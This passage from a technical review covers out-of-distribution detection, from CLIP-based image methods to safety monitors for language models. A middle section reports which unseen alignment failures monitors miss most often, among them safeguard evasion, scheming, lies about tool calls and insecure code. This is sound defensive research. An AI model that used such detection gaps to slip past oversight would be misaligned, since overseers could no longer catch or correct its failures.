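This is the softmax score with similarities in place of logits. Softmax has a different effect here because CLIP's similarities vary much less than a trained classifier's logits. Suppose there are 100 classes. A normal image has a similarity of 0.26 to its own class and 0.15 to each of the others, while an outlier has 0.27 to one class and 0.23 to each of the rest. The outlier looks more normal if judged by its highest similarity alone. With τ = 1, the highest probabilities are 1.12% for the normal image and 1.04% for the outlier, so softmax ranks them correctly.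 As with ODIN's high temperatures, the ranking depends on the average gap between the most similar class and the others. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the normal data, softmax reduced the average FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7%.

The table compares MCM with two detectors that add a trained linear classifier to CLIP's image features. All three use the larger of two CLIP models, with ImageNet as the normal data.

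| Detector | Labelled training images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 38.2% | 91.5% |
| Softmax score, linear classifier | ImageNet | 53.7% | 85.7% |
| Energy, linear classifier | ImageNet | 29.4% | 93.5% |

The energy score with a trained classifier does better than MCM on both measures, although Ming and colleagues say that MCM outperforms methods that require training. MCM's main advantage is that the same model works for many tasks without retraining. The developer still needs some normal images to set a threshold that accepts 95% of them.

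MCM also uses a different definition of an outlier. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain that for CLIP an outlier is an image that fits none of the class names the user provides, whatever the pretraining data contained. A photograph of a wolf is an outlier if the classes are "cat" and "dog", but not if the user adds "wolf".

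### Outliers written as text

Other methods also give CLIP the names of possible outlier classes, which are things that normal images don't show. In 2021, Fort and colleagues proposed adding these names and using their total probability as the score. The following invented example uses "cat" and "dog" as the known classes, "crane" and "harbour" as the added names, and a temperature of 0.01.

| Image | Similarity to "cat" | "dog" | "crane" | "harbour" | Total probability of added words |
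|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.0003% |
| Truck | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 95% |

Without the added words, the model would classify the truck as a cat with a probability of 88%. With them, most of this probability goes to "crane". That is the wrong word for a truck, so the added words don't have to name the outlier exactly.

Developers rarely know which outliers to expect. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore take a vast number of "negative labels" from large collections of words, choosing them by their distance from the known class names. These words work like surrogate outliers but take almost no effort to collect.

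*NegAS* (2026) extends the idea to finding objects within images and has a language model propose the words. It scores each word by its lowest similarity to any known class and keeps the words with the lowest scores. Taken literally, this rule could keep "lorry" when the known classes are "cat" and "truck", because "lorry" is so unlike "cat". Real trucks would then look like outliers. Scoring words by their highest similarity instead would avoid this.

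Words far from every known class are unlikely to cause false alarms, but they may not help detect near-OOD images. A method called EOE instead asks a language model for categories that look like a known class, such as three that resemble a horse. Using these words should detect more near-OOD images, but with a greater risk of rejecting images of horses.

#### Learned negative prompts

Matching images to a fixed phrase such as "not a photo of a cat" works poorly in CLIP, according to the developers of LSN and NegPrompt, two methods that Miyai and colleagues describe. Both methods replace the fixed phrase with vectors trained on a few labelled normal images. LSN learns separate negative prompts for each class. NegPrompt learns general templates that work with any class name, so a developer can add classes that had no training images. A third method, CLIPN, needs no normal images. It trains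 an additional text encoder to represent "no", using a large general collection of captioned images.

### Do these methods count as supervised?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, sort methods by whether they use outlier images and whether they use outlier texts. They point out that "unknown" often means only that a method has no images of a class, though it may well have the class's name.

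| Outlier images | Outlier texts | Example | Where the outliers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | MCM | None used |
| No | Yes | Negative labels | Large collections of words |
| Yes | No | LoCoOp | Backgrounds of normal images |
| Yes | Yes | ID-like | Random crops of normal images, with learned prompts |

All four examples are unsupervised by the convention used here, because any negative words or image fragments they use are artificial outliers rather than identified real ones. But it makes sense to count the method of Fort and colleagues as supervised if the added names are those of the actual outlier classes, because these names give CLIP much the same information as labelled examples would.

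#### Has the model already seen the outliers?

Pretraining complicates this classification. CLIP was probably trained on many captioned pictures of wolves, so it can distinguish a wolf from a dog. Nobody labelled those pictures as outliers, so MCM remains unsupervised. But its results don't show how well it would detect something absent from the pretraining data. In their survey, Li and colleagues call this problem information leakage and warn that it can inflate results, particularly for methods that use outlier texts. They recommend testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs.

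*COOkeD* (2025) reports that CLIP is very poor at detecting near-OOD images when the normal images come from an unfamiliar domain. On textures, a small ResNet-18 trained on the normal images clearly outperforms it. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) finds that the source of the pretraining data affects detection more than the amount does. It also finds that CLIP models that classify the normal images more accurately tend to detect outliers better.

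Wang and colleagues found no clear relation between detection performance and how similar a dataset was to CLIP's pretraining images. They measured average feature similarity, which doesn't show whether a particular outlier class appeared in pretraining. A more direct test would compare two models pretrained on the same data, except with the outlier classes removed for one. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with its own pretraining images as surrogate outliers, and detection got worse. They suggest that pushing these images away from the normal data damages the features CLIP had learned from them.

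### What is normal for text?

For a language model, an input can be unusual in its topic, its style or what it asks for. A question about cooking might be an outlier for a bank's chatbot but not for a general assistant. A harmless recipe in Swahili is unusual in form for a detector trained only on English. A harmful request in polite English may look ordinary in topic and style even though the developer wants to catch it. For safety purposes, "normal" therefore has to mean a request that is both ordinary and acceptable, and an OOD detector can only approximate this by measuring how familiar a text is.

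*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) notes that OOD detection for text commonly uses a text classifier with a softmax or energy score. Safety filters are usually supervised. A guard model, for example, is a language model trained on labelled examples to classify prompts or conversations as safe or unsafe. The alternative is to fit a detector only to ordinary text and flag whatever differs from it.

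### Guard models on unseen failures

A commercial guard model is hard to test on new kinds of harm because its training data may already include them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard model on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data and used them as tests. These include attempts to get around a model's safeguards, lies about failed tool calls, extreme flattery, scheming and insecure computer code.

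They then combined the guard model with two OOD detectors, both fitted only to safe conversations. One uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a conversation. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations. The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

with the largest λ that doesn't reduce the share of known harms caught. Each system returns a score, and Feng and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table gives the results for a model with 9 billion parameters. Its last column shows how often each system flags safe conversations translated into Swahili.

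| System | Known harms missed | Unseen failures missed, average | Safe Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 8.9% | 56.9% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 8.7% | 55.2% | 98.4% |
| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis | 8.9% | 54.3% | 97.8% |

Like earlier detectors trained on a narrow set of outliers, the guard model misses far more unseen failures than known ones. Adding both detectors reduces misses by about 7 percentage points, but the benefit varies by type of failure. Misses on attempts to get around safeguards fall from 53.7% to 30.0%, while every system in the table misses at least 98% of the insecure code. Perplexity works poorly for failures such as false claims about tool calls, because a few surprising words hardly change the average over a long conversation. Across six models of different sizes, the average gain from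 adding both detectors ranged from 0.4 to 7.5 points.

Loosening the guard model's threshold can help nearly as much as adding a detector. If the guard alone may flag 2% of ordinary safe conversations instead of 1%, it misses 55.9% of unseen failures and avoids the alarms on Swahili that the Mahalanobis distance causes. The case for adding a detector is stronger when the guard with the Mahalanobis distance may also flag 2%, because it then misses only 43.7%.

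Training on the labelled harms also improves the OOD detector. When Feng and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using the original language model instead of the trained guard, the combined system missed 60.6% of unseen failures, almost as many as the guard alone. The combined system is supervised with either model. Feng and colleagues didn't test the Mahalanobis distance or perplexity on its own.

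Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance reduced the false alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without increasing the misses. But developers can make this correction only after they notice that the detector rejects a harmless kind of input.

### Detectors fitted only to ordinary prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) tests T3, a detector trained without any harmful text. T3 starts with about 40,000 safe prompts from instruction datasets. Three pretrained text encoders each turn a prompt into a vector, and for each encoder T3 calculates four measures of how the prompt's neighbours overlap with those of the safe prompts. A one-class support vector machine or a mixture of Gaussians then learns which combinations of these twelve numbers are normal. Two of the four measures also depend on the other prompts in the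 test batch, so a prompt's score can change from one batch to another.

The table shows how many safe prompts each system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. This is the reverse of FPR95 as defined here. LlamaGuard and PolyGuard are guard models trained on labelled examples. The last column shows results for the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine.

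| Harmful text | LlamaGuard, verdict | LlamaGuard, score | PolyGuard | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval, hate speech | 100% | 48.6% | 25.9% | 4.1% |
| OffensEval, offensive language | 100% | 70.0% | 53.2% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 100% | 36.0% | 64.5% | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails, harmful requests | 100% | 93.7% | 72.7% | 87.6% |
| XSTest, prompts close to the line | 100% | 91.0% | 87.1% | 87.6% |

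The two LlamaGuard columns compare the model's verdicts with a score derived from the same model. LlamaGuard normally answers "safe" or "unsafe", and on these tests its answers catch fewer than 95% of the harmful prompts. An operator who needs to catch 95% has no threshold to lower and can only reject everything. Ganguly and colleagues obtained the score by applying softmax to LlamaGuard's logits for the two answers. With this score, an operator can catch 95% of the hate speech while accepting about half of the safe prompts.

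T3 does extremely well on the first two tests, but their design makes them easier than they look. The harmful texts come from each benchmark, while the safe ones always come from the instruction collections. A detector can therefore succeed by recognising that an insult doesn't look like an instruction, without recognising that it is harmful. The same problem affects the finding that T3, fitted to English text, works in more than 14 languages. If T3 flagged a German text only because it was German, that would count as a success.

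The other three tests fit this explanation. When harmful text takes the form of an ordinary request, T3 loses most of its advantage. Its AUROC is 58.0% on XSTest, not far above chance, and on HarmBench it flags more safe prompts than LlamaGuard's score does.

#### When safe and harmful text share a source

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by including the safe portions of their test benchmarks in the normal data. They used the internal activations of six language models, recorded at the end of each response. A sparse autoencoder converts these activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero. In some of the models, about 100 of 16,384 features are active for a typical input.

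One of their detectors groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. If z(x) is the feature vector of input x, μ_c the centre of the nearest cluster and M the set of features kept, the score is

S(x) = Σ_{j∈M} |zⱼ(x) − μ_{c,j}|

Chen and colleagues compared several such unsupervised detectors with a linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the supervised classifier had an AUROC of 97–99%, and the best unsupervised detector for each model had 90–94%. The gap looks larger at a fixed threshold with 5% false alarms, where the supervised classifier missed 4–10% of the unsafe examples and the best unsupervised detector missed 28–54%.

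This comparison favours the supervised classifier, because its training covered the kinds of harm in the test, whereas Feng and colleagues tested unfamiliar kinds. The new detectors also improve little on older methods. Averaged over the five larger models, their AUROCs were 90.4% and 90.9%, compared with 90.3% for a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the ordinary activations.

#### Unfamiliar but harmless text

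Chen and colleagues' detector had trouble with harmless text from new sources, as the Mahalanobis distance did with Swahili. With its threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe text, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new text, depending on the language model. If unsafe prompts are rare, such false alarms would far outnumber the correct ones.

Raising the threshold would let more unsafe text through, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the score separately in each cluster:

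S′(x) = a_c · S(x) + b_c

Using the same a and b for every cluster, with a > 0, would leave the ranking unchanged. Using different values for each cluster can change the ranking, which helps because unsafe text and unfamiliar harmless text tend to fall into different clusters. When these values were fitted using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless text, the detector flagged at most 4.1% of the remaining harmless text.

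The adjustment makes the detector supervised, and 1% of the unsafe examples can still be a lot of data. For one model, a single cluster contained over 60,000 unsafe examples, so 1% of them is more than 600. The harmless text used for the adjustment also came from the same two sources as the test, so the results don't show how the detector would handle a third source.

A system could collect such examples while in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that flags a prompt as unfamiliar when its OOD score crosses a threshold, then learns from the flagged prompts. The 992 prompts in its learning experiment were all attacks that the detector had correctly identified. In practice, the flagged prompts would also include harmless ones, and learning to reject those could cause more false alarms, as with the contaminated collections of suspected outliers in Balachandran's experiments.
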